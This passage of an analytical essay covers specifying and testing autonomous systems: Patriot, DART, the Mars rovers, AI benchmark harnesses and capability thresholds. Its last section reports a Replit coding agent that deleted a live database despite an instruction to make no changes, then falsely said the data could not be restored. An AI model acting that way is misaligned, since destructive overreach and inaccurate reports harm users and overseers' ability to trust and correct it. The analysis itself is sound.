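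A list of functions can still leave out how they change during use. The people Spayne and colleagues interviewed agreed that operators should be able to turn autonomy up and down like the volume on a radio. A description of such a system would have to state which settings are available, who may change them and when. Even a complete description would leave out how often the machine succeeds, as SAE's levels do. The European Defence Agency expects its taxonomy to improve safety, trust and regulation. This is plausible, but the agency does not report these improvements as results.

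### Too broad, too narrow or impossible to test

Poorly worded requirements cause problems later, when testers have to check whether a system meets them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. A team might write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other because the tool is an object. It might then list the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that may end up on a workbench. Adding more and more detail eventually leaves the designer nothing to decide, but if the team deletes every requirement it cannot test, the designer has only a general goal to work from.

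Requirements for human operators can leave a great deal unsaid, but requirements for an uncrewed aircraft have to include things a human wingman already knows, such as staying out of the lead pilot's line of fire. The setting is also uncertain, so the same manoeuvre may be right in one situation and wrong in another.

The Department of Defense recommends involving people who know how to test autonomous behaviour while the requirements are still being written. The requirements should state what the system must achieve, and specify how only if the method itself matters. They should set out which decisions the system will make, the minimum capability it needs and its assumed operating limits, and they should be checked for contradictions. The department also recommends using measurable goals wherever possible and leaving room for changes and unforeseen failures.

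This advice conflicts somewhat with the Mitchell Institute's. The department warns that a machine's best way of doing a job may differ greatly from a person's, while Penney and colleagues model their categories on how pilots think. Their categories may help a pilot explain what is needed, but a buyer who copies them into a contract could end up paying for a system that imitates a pilot when a different design would do the job better. The two also differ on what counts as autonomy. Penney and colleagues associate it with machine learning, whereas the department's guidance also covers systems that decide by complex written rules.

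The department says better requirements lower costs, speed up development and improve safety, but it gives no figures. It acknowledges that such requirements take more work at the start and need specialists, and that some goals are hard to quantify.

### Rewriting one requirement

The requirement "The aircraft shall fly autonomously in formation with a crewed fighter" gives engineers little to design or test against. A testable version might read as follows, with numbers invented for illustration.

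| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Task | Take the position that the lead pilot assigns, one kilometre from the fighter, and hold it for 20 minutes without further commands |
| Conditions | By day and night, in clear air and cloud, between 1,000 and 12,000 metres, while the fighter turns at up to 4 g and the data link drops out for up to ten seconds at a time |
| Measure | Share of 20-minute runs in which the aircraft never strays more than 150 metres from its position |
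| Threshold | At least 95 percent of runs |
| Confidence | 90 percent |

The requirement now says "without further commands" instead of "autonomously", which makes clear that the pilot chooses the position and the aircraft decides how to stay there. Engineers can meet it using radar, cameras, written rules or machine learning. The commander has to supply the conditions because he knows how the fighter will fly, and the buyer has to agree to the threshold and confidence level because these determine the cost of testing.

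An aircraft that succeeds in exactly 95 percent of runs has a 9.9 percent chance (0.95^45) of completing 45 in a row. Forty-five clean runs, or 15 hours of formation flying, therefore meet the requirement. But an aircraft that succeeds in 99 percent of runs would pass this test only 64 percent of the time. Allowing one failure in 77 runs gives almost the same protection against accepting a bad aircraft and raises the 99 percent aircraft's chance of passing to 82 percent, but it requires nearly 11 more hours of flying.

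The testers also have to spread the runs over the stated conditions, since 45 runs on sunny afternoons provide little evidence of how the aircraft performs in cloud at night. If the commander wants 95 percent reliability in each of the four combinations of day or night and clear air or cloud, the aircraft needs 45 failure-free runs in each, or 180 in all.

Collisions need a separate requirement because a commander may tolerate an aircraft that drifts out of position once in 20 runs, but not one that hits the fighter that often. If the commander will accept one collision in 100,000 flight hours, the testers would need about 230,000 hours without a collision to reach the same 90 percent confidence. In practice, they would have to rely on simulation and count how often the aircraft came too close, much as designers of collision-avoidance tests for drones do.

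A requirement can pass all these checks and still be wrong. For example, if fighters in combat fly ten kilometres from their missile trucks, the test accurately measures the wrong skill.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and launches missiles at those its crew decides to engage. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called this a substantial success. But Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the two aircraft made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US units.

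The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. They were definite enough for a computer to apply, but they did not suit the conditions in which the Patriot crew was using them.

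Several other things had to go wrong. The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley puts the time at under ten seconds. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

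The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights, so it would have scored above 99.99 percent on a test that measured the share of friendly flights it did not shoot down. Yet nearly one in five of its engagements was against a friendly aircraft. A better requirement would have limited how many friendly aircraft Patriot fired on in airspace that crowded, including aircraft whose identification equipment had failed.

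The Army already had warnings, so missing information cannot fully explain the error. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but developers did not fully correct the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate and never tested whether they could. In *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of testing, told Government Executive that tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems in telling friend from foe. The Defense Science Board, which had seen the identification system perform poorly in many exercises, was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

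*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the Tornado's identification equipment failed and that the crew that shot it down followed existing procedures. The British board accepted both points but counted the procedures and training among the causes. A crew that follows procedures can still shoot down a friendly aircraft, so its compliance does not show that the procedures were sound.

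The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to the identification system and better information sharing. More control helps only if operators have the time and skill to use it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's warning that someone who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgement. When the Army later tested upgraded Patriot software, Hawley's team found that similar misidentifications were still far too common. The crews had not received adequate training for the test, which made it hard to judge how much the new software had helped.

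### Refusals leave little trace

Few records exist of commanders refusing to use a useful autonomous system, because such a refusal does not lead to a board of inquiry. Penney and colleagues predict that pilots will resist uncrewed wingmen, but they do not document a case of commanders leaving a sound system unused.

Spayne and colleagues report that the cost of proving autonomous systems safe has stopped some from getting beyond the concept stage. Nobody found out how well those systems would have worked, so it is unclear whether this was excessive caution. In Hawley's closest example, which is civilian, the US aviation regulator abandoned an automated air traffic control system after spending more than $3.5 billion on it. Controllers were reluctant to accept the system, but tests also suggested that it might be too unreliable to use, so their caution may have been correct.

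Armed forces could collect better evidence by recording each mission on which a commander chose not to use an available autonomous system, and why. Investigators could then compare those reasons with the system's test results. Without such records, the public evidence will make overtrust look like the more common error, even if it is not.

### Harm from firing and harm from holding fire

A weapon's specification has to do more than limit mistaken shots, because a Patriot battery that never fires will never hit a friendly aircraft. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) compares how civilian and defence standards treat this problem. Civilian engineers generally try to reduce the risk of harm to a level that society tolerates. A weapon has to cause some harm on purpose, so a successful interception would count as a safety problem under a strict civilian definition of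 safety.

Braun and colleagues therefore distinguish between unintended harm caused by the system, intended harm to an attacker, and harm from the attack itself. Debris from an interceptor that lands on a house is unintended harm, which engineers should reduce. Destroying the incoming missile is the system's purpose, so military decisions and the laws of war should govern it. The comparison should also include the damage an unstopped missile would do, because preventing that damage is the main reason for accepting the other risks.

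A testable requirement should limit both how many friendly aircraft a battery may fire on and how many real missiles it may let through. Stricter criteria for classifying a target as a hostile missile would probably have protected the Tornado, but criteria that were too strict could have left troops undefended. If a buyer specifies only one limit, engineers may meet it by allowing more errors of the other kind.

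Braun and colleagues admit that the harm from an attack is extremely hard to calculate because it depends on what an enemy will do. A buyer who exaggerates the threat can therefore justify almost any weapon. Under the US military safety standard they examine, the procuring authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The people under the falling debris may have had no say in that decision, and may tolerate much less risk in peacetime than under attack. Braun and colleagues, who are automotive engineers, propose a way to organise the argument but have not tested whether it leads to better decisions.

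### Definitions that outlast their purpose

Developing a weapon can take decades, as Braun and colleagues note, and by then the threat may have changed. The meaning of "autonomous" can change too. Spayne and colleagues note that the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War counted as an autonomous weapon by earlier standards, but engineers would now call it automatic or automated. A contract that fixed the meaning of "autonomous" could therefore become misleading before the aircraft entered service.

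Requiring a fixed level can also restrict design. Penney and colleagues observe that training a level 4 navigation system may be quicker than writing all the rules for a level 3 one. A buyer who insisted on level 3 because it seemed more modest could then pay more for a less adaptable aircraft. Penney and colleagues say their framework is not a specification or a standard, and they want an Air Force office to own and revise it.

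The objection is much stronger against labels than against requirements that describe results. "Stay within 150 metres of the assigned position" applies whatever technology flies the aircraft. But the conditions and thresholds still become outdated, and small changes can escape notice. Patriot entered service in the early 1980s as a defence against aircraft, and over 25 years the Army gradually turned the crew from operators into supervisors of a computer. Hawley found that neither training nor testing kept up. No single upgrade had made the old assumptions obviously wrong, so a buyer would do better to set dates for checking such assumptions than to wait for someone to notice a problem.

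## Spacecraft and planetary rovers: the preference for what has flown before

A space agency often builds only one copy of a spacecraft and usually cannot repair it after launch. Each mission adds only one success or failure to a very short record. Engineers therefore prefer parts, software and manoeuvres that have already worked in space. In its summary of a 2022 workshop on autonomous spacecraft, AIAA, the American professional society for aerospace engineers, endorsed this preference as a way to manage risk.

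The preference for designs that have flown before is sensible because a real flight exposes them to launch, vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures, which reveals many mistakes that a laboratory would miss. But a few successful flights are weak statistical evidence of reliability. At 95 percent confidence, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent, and five in a row with a rate of up to 45 percent. Engineers can supplement the few flights they have with simulations and expert estimates like those for Autosub3.

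Preferring proven designs helps engineers avoid using a system that is not ready, but it also makes them more likely to reject one that is. Planners leave a capability out of the next mission because it has no flight record, which keeps it from gaining one. Participants in AIAA's workshop did not know whether missions look alike because the familiar designs are best or because planners are staying in a "comfort zone". Engineers can also underestimate risk by reusing a proven design for a job it has never done, as happened with NASA's DART spacecraft in 2005.

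### How DART hit its target

The Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) was supposed to approach an old military communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre near it without help from the ground. Its designers gave it no way to receive commands. It launched on 15 April 2005 and ran into the satellite less than 11 hours later, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*. (NASA later gave the same name to an unrelated spacecraft that it deliberately crashed into an asteroid.)

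DART continually estimated its position and speed and compared them with its sensors' measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from a GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was off by about 0.6 metres a second, which adds up to a position error of about 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. Shortly before launch, engineers had lowered the gain, a setting that controlled how strongly new measurements corrected the estimate. With the lower gain the estimate never recovered, so DART reset it about every three minutes and wasted fuel on unnecessary course corrections.

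At close range, a more accurate sensor should have measured the distance to the satellite. The software switched on that measurement only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, located 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. It could then aim at the satellite with increasing accuracy but could not tell how far away the satellite was. DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second, while its navigation data showed the satellite 130 metres away and the gap widening. The collision-avoidance system had switched on 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same wrong data.

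The requirement for collision avoidance was vague enough to allow designs that would not work. The navigation software had a precise requirement, to tolerate speed errors of up to 2 metres a second, but it failed with an error less than a third as large. Simulations before launch did not reveal this because they used error-free speed readings. Most of the team thought the software ignored those readings, so nobody fixed the known error in the receiver's speed readings or added it to the simulation.

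Reviewers missed several chances to find these mistakes. The contractor, Orbital Sciences, did not notice in its own reviews that the sphere was too small. NASA's project managers had ruled that examining raw test data was not part of the agency oversight team's job. Analysts had considered what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not what would happen if it worked badly. Under pressure to launch on time, the team skipped the tests that would have exposed the problem with the lower gain.

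Orbital Sciences had taken much of the design from its Pegasus rocket. A fixed, timed sequence of commands had worked well for launching satellites, but it could not adapt to unexpected events near another spacecraft. The software had flown successfully only under different operating conditions. NASA's safety office later advised the agency to check that inherited software suits its new mission and to test it fully.

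Missing standards explain only part of this failure, since the safety office also concluded that the project had not applied NASA's existing engineering standards. *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006) quotes the chief investigator, Scott Croomes, as saying, "There was not one single cause." By launch, NASA had also become much less willing to see DART fail, but the project's risk management did not reflect this. The agency had chosen DART in 2001 as a cheap, high-risk experiment with a proposed cost of $47 million. By launch it had cost $110 million and become a prominent part of NASA's plans for the Moon and Mars.

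### Two rovers and several meanings of "autonomous"

Self-driving on Mars is a better test of whether caution was justified, because NASA has since used it over tens of kilometres. A radio signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover live. Its drivers can send it a complete path, or they can use AutoNav, NASA's name for sending a destination and letting the rover find a way around rocks and steep ground.

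Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has driven about 6 percent of its distance autonomously, compared with about 90 percent for Perseverance, which landed in 2021, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). The size of this increase depends on what counts as autonomous. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also puts Perseverance's share above 90 percent, but its breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover was free to choose its own way around hazards for only 75 percent of the distance. For another 23 percent, it followed a path sent from Earth.

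The higher figure probably includes stretches where the rover assessed the ground without choosing the route. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of measure when it reports that AutoNav "evaluated" 88 percent of the rover's first 17.7 kilometres.

By a still broader measure, Curiosity was highly autonomous too. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues report in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* that for over 88 percent of its driving, the rover used visual odometry, which compares photographs of the ground to measure how far it has actually moved. A reader who compared the two 88 percent figures could conclude that nothing had changed between the rovers.

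| Measure | Curiosity | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven with visual odometry | over 88% | over 99% |
| Distance reported as autonomous | about 6% | about 90% |
| Self-driving speed | about 20 metres an hour | 93 metres an hour |
| Longest drive in one Martian day | 142.5 metres | 411.7 metres |

Curiosity's figures for visual odometry and its longest drive cover its first seven years.

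### Faster computers or greater willingness

Perseverance's higher speed comes mostly from better computers and software. Curiosity's wheels can cover a metre in 24 seconds, but taking and processing the pictures for visual odometry adds 47 seconds to each step, usually a metre long. That limits the rover to about 50 metres an hour, even without hazard detection. Perseverance has a second computer and a chip that speeds up image processing, so it can plan its route while its wheels are turning. Michael McHenry, who works on the rover's mobility, told The Robot Report that his team had made AutoNav four or five times faster, which agrees with the speeds in the table.

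*Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) notes that Perseverance inherited its driving mechanisms from Curiosity, so stronger motors are an unlikely explanation.

Curiosity could not have made the longer drives even if its operators had been more willing, because it was too slow. Perseverance covered its record 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates both rovers for NASA. At 20 metres an hour, Curiosity would have needed more than 20 hours to cover the same distance.

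How much of its driving a rover does by itself depends on what its team wants and is willing to risk. Curiosity's team had good reasons to limit self-driving. About 14 months after landing, they found an alarming number of cracks in the rover's wheels, as Rankin, Patel and colleagues (2022) describe in *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage*. Later the rover partly sank into sand. The team then favoured slower drives with constant checks for slipping, and concern about the wheels sometimes led them not to let the rover choose a detour. Many drives were also short because scientists wanted to examine a nearby rock. Curiosity's low share of self-driving is therefore weak evidence that its team overestimated the risk.

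Perseverance has more durable wheels than Curiosity, and its scientists wanted long drives between sampling sites. In 2022 its team planned a campaign to reach an ancient river delta more than 5 kilometres away. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team gave priority to self-driving and kept science to a minimum. Maimone and colleagues credit both the computers and the strategy of long drives for the rover's progress, but they do not measure the two separately. Separating them would be difficult because faster computers also made the team more willing to use self-driving, which had used a lot of driving time on Curiosity. Perseverance averages 93 metres an hour when it drives itself and 82 when it follows a path sent from Earth.

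Perseverance's slope limit is better evidence of excessive caution, because the rover and its computers stayed the same. When it landed, its settings prevented it from driving itself up slopes steeper than 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of a Curiosity test vehicle in pure sand. The limit hardly mattered for three years on the crater floor. Then, for two months in 2024, Perseverance could not drive itself at all because the ground was too steep, too rocky or both.

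Engineers ran simulations, raised the slope limit and changed some commands and software. On its way out of the crater, Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt self-driving on slopes above 20 degrees. The old limit had been too strict for some of this ground, but the concern behind it was reasonable. On one sandy slope of about 20 degrees, the wheels slipped by more than 94 percent, and the team gave up on reaching the rocks there.

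The time saved by self-driving is less certain. Perseverance crossed a field of boulders in six driving days, and Tyler Del Sesto of the rover team estimated that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more (Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*). Del Sesto knows the rovers well, but his comparison is untested because Curiosity has never driven through that field.

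### Extending trust in steps

Operators gave the rovers more freedom gradually. In August 2013, Curiosity planned part of a drive within an area that its drivers had already judged safe. The following week it drove onto ground they could not check in advance, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Curiosity Debuts Autonomous Navigation*. The rovers also have an intermediate mode in which they stop for obstacles but do not drive around them.

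Engineers treat new software similarly. Before updating Perseverance in August 2025, they could not finish testing because they had removed wheel motors from the rover's twin on Earth for another test. They installed the update on schedule but left the new driving features off until they could test them. That December, the team used generative AI to choose waypoints for drives of 210 and 246 metres. They first ran the commands on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

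By then, uncertainty about the rover's position was the main limit on the length of a drive (JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars*). Perseverance can now reduce this uncertainty by matching its photographs to a map made from orbit. The calculation runs on a commercial processor that engineers had put on board to communicate with the helicopter Ingenuity. The processor is more than 20 times faster than the rover's main computers, but its memory has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 unreliable bits there.

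Engineers blocked off the processor's faulty memory and had the rover repeat the calculation, accepting a position only if two answers agreed to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed because of a memory problem, but the next two agreed and the rover used the result. The processor had been sent to Mars for a less critical job, so engineers could learn its weaknesses before relying on it for navigation. Other new technology could build a flight record in the same way.

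The team has become bolder in some ways, but not about changing software. Curiosity received 13 small software fixes in its first ten years, about one every nine months, while Perseverance has received one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues explain that Perseverance has to keep working until a later mission can collect its samples, so its managers accept less risk from software changes.

### What five professionals said

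Companies that build space robots have similar concerns, but they also worry about cost. For *Robot, Take the Joystick* (2024), Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals, most of them managers or executives, from five companies. Several planned to give new robots little autonomy until they had tested the robots enough in space. One said developing autonomy can mean "spending $100 to save a nickel", while another expected it to pay off over many missions. A company that leaves autonomy out of a one-off spacecraft may therefore be saving money rather than overestimating the risk.

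The interviews also contain examples of both errors. To increase people's trust, one company let them abort an operation, although an abort at the wrong moment could make the operation more dangerous. Another participant thought many people in the industry have "a false sense of security" about autonomy. Five interviews are too few to show how common either error is. Developers of autonomous systems may also be too quick to blame customers' doubts on resistance to change.

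### Shared words, records and places to test

NASA, the Department of the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, have tried to address these problems together. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* (Jones, Stafford and colleagues, 2021) reports that the lack of a common language hindered their discussions, so the three organizations agreed on definitions, including separate ones for "trusted" and "trustworthy". A system is trusted if it has met someone's threshold of confidence, and trustworthy if it should meet that threshold. People overtrust a system that is trusted but not trustworthy, and undertrust one that is trustworthy but not trusted.

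The partnership's definition of autonomy is not enough to determine whether Perseverance is 75 or 90 percent autonomous. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) is more useful for this because it lists assessing hazards and planning motion as separate functions, so a rover team could report a percentage for each.

The partnership also recommended that future missions store data on anomalies (unexpected spacecraft behaviour) and that a group of existing missions start sharing theirs. Suppose 30 owners each dock one spacecraft once, all using the same software, and none fails. Each owner alone can rule out only failure rates above 95 percent, but together they can rule out rates above 9.5 percent. Owners would need detailed records to judge whether the flights were similar enough to combine.

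Fifteen experts rated 11 obstacles to trusted autonomy in space. The lack of public anomaly data was the only one that most of them thought could be solved with little new technology. The main difficulty is that manufacturers are reluctant to share their failures. AIAA's workshop suggested removing identifying details from the data, which would protect companies' reputations but might also remove information that other engineers need. Engineers also have to use the records they have, and NASA's investigators found that the DART team could have avoided many of its mistakes by applying documented lessons from earlier missions.

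Jones and colleagues also recommend better education for operators and safe places to test autonomous systems, including in space. They suggest using spacecraft near the end of their lives, so that little would be lost if a test failed. MUBLCOM was a target of this kind, since it had finished its main mission before DART hit it. It started working again after the collision.

A test site would let engineers build a record for a new capability before an important mission depends on it, but they would still have to agree on what counts as a pass. In 2021 the partnership listed the remaining gaps, one of which was the lack of internationally recognised standards for avoiding collisions between satellites. AIAA's workshop proposed developing testing standards that would define "spaceworthiness", much as aviation authorities define when an aircraft is airworthy.

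## AI agents: benchmark scores without agreed operating conditions

It is often unclear which system people mean when they discuss an AI agent, whereas engineers can argue about how much of its driving Perseverance does by itself and still know which machine they mean. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses each action in a task itself. The model only produces text, so other software, known as the harness, carries out the commands in that text, such as a web search or a change to a file. The harness then returns the results to the model, which chooses the next action.

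The same model can pose different risks depending on the software, tools and permissions around it. Suppose a model that processes a company's invoices gets the bank account wrong on one invoice in 1,000. If the agent may only draft payments and a clerk catches 19 of every 20 mistakes, one payment in 20,000 goes to the wrong account. If the agent has permission to pay, one in 1,000 does. If it can also read incoming email, a fraudster can send it a false notice that a supplier has changed banks. The model's test scores are the same in each case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone.

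### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent must work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and its score reflects how many actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, but it scored only 70.3 percent on the standard test setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

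ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, uses two harnesses. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

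| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapter and lower without it. (Fable's 97.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model. It is almost certainly an adapter score, since Fable's standard score is so much lower.) The amount of reasoning a model does before it acts also affects scores far more on the standard harness than with the adapter. Across six levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent on the standard harness and between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

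The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter is closer to what a customer would use. The adapter also seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember why they made their last move. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions with the adapter than the median person did on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most real work.

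OpenAI had raised the problem in July 2026, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The company found that its scores tripled when it enabled two settings, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that condenses old material (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)). It argued that a benchmark always tests the setup as well as the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that shared settings keep comparisons fair. Both points are right, but anyone who took 7.8 percent as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated both its usefulness and the harm it could do.

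OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9 percent score to declare a new era of artificial general intelligence when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize published both scores the same day and said it was not claiming that the model had reached general intelligence. Its labels let readers see how the score OpenAI chose was obtained, though they did not prevent OpenAI from choosing it. NIST's robot testers go further and require each manufacturer to keep one configuration for the whole suite of tests.

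### Capability thresholds in place of risk

AI developers have to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. In older industries, regulators set such limits in terms of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

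The developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability, such as being able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, that trigger specified safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds show harm is possible but often leave out other factors that determine the risk, including who wants to attack and how well the targets can defend themselves.

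A threshold can therefore be too strict for one agent and too lenient for another. Suppose a developer restricts any agent that succeeds in more than 20 percent of attempted break-ins. Agent A succeeds in 50 percent, but only vetted security firms can use it, and their staff misuse it ten times a year, resulting in five break-ins. Agent B succeeds in 5 percent, but anyone can download it, and criminals try it 10,000 times a year, resulting in 500 break-ins. The threshold restricts Agent A but not Agent B, which leads to 100 times as many break-ins.

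Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the test setup. If a developer had set a threshold of 90 percent on a test whose scores varied with the harness as they do on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have crossed it with the adapter but stayed well below it on the standard harness. A developer that wanted to avoid costly safeguards would have an incentive to choose the setup that produces the lower score.

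Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers compare a model with human performance, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a steady rise in risk. If each release is 10 percent riskier than the last, every step looks small, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point. Waymo's comparison with human drivers has its own difficulties, but its baseline does not change when a competitor releases a new car.

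Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explain that the usual methods for estimating likelihood and severity assume engineers can list the ways a system may fail. Engineers can do this reasonably well for a reactor, but it is harder for a general-purpose agent, which works in open-ended settings and can produce mistakes that look like good work. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that is.

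One proposal is to break a harm into steps and estimate the chance of each. Another is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, which can represent how one step affects the next. The two methods can give very different estimates. Suppose an attack has two stages. Half of the attackers are skilled and pass each stage 90 percent of the time, while the rest pass each 10 percent of the time. The average pass rate at each stage is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives a 25 percent chance of success. The true figure is 41 percent, because most attackers who pass the first stage are skilled.

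Many of the numbers in such models still have to come from experts. The Autosub3 panel disagreed widely even with a record of faults to judge, and experts on AI-enabled attacks usually have less evidence. Precise estimates are therefore suspect, but unlike the threshold, a rough range with stated assumptions would still show that Agent B is more dangerous than Agent A.

### What benchmark questions leave out

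Developers cannot apply a capability threshold unless they test the relevant capability. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how far popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort them by capability and tendency. One question could count towards several categories.

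| Capability or tendency in the EU's list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
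| Automating AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues assigned 844 questions to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Of these, 813 concerned misalignment with human values. Most of those 813 tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model with that knowledge can still take harmful actions, such as deleting a customer's files.

The large counts also overstate the coverage. Much of the first category consists of ordinary exam questions, where any wrong answer counted as a falsehood. More than half of the collection comes from one benchmark, MMLU. Its 115,700 questions appear to include about 100,000 practice items that developers do not use for scoring.

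The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, though coding ability bears directly on cyberattacks and AI research. They also did not analyse SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, though they list it among the industry's benchmarks. Experts checked the AI's sorting by labelling 597 questions by hand and found substantial agreement. But a category with five questions in 194,955 would probably not appear in such a sample, so the check provides little information about the rarest categories.

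The study shows that a high score on these six general benchmarks is almost no evidence about whether an agent will evade oversight or misuse its tools. Developers may still test for such behaviour in other ways.

### A deleted database and ten-step agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

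Lemkin had treated an instruction as if it were a permission. The model processes an instruction as more text and may not follow it. Permissions are set in the surrounding software, and the agent could not have deleted the live database without access to it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

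Software engineers had kept development and production databases separate for decades, but, as with DART, people had not applied that practice to a new system. A statement of what the agent could access would probably have warned Lemkin, but Replit was selling ease of use to people who might not know to ask for one. Commercial incentives and the lack of such a statement could both explain the failure.

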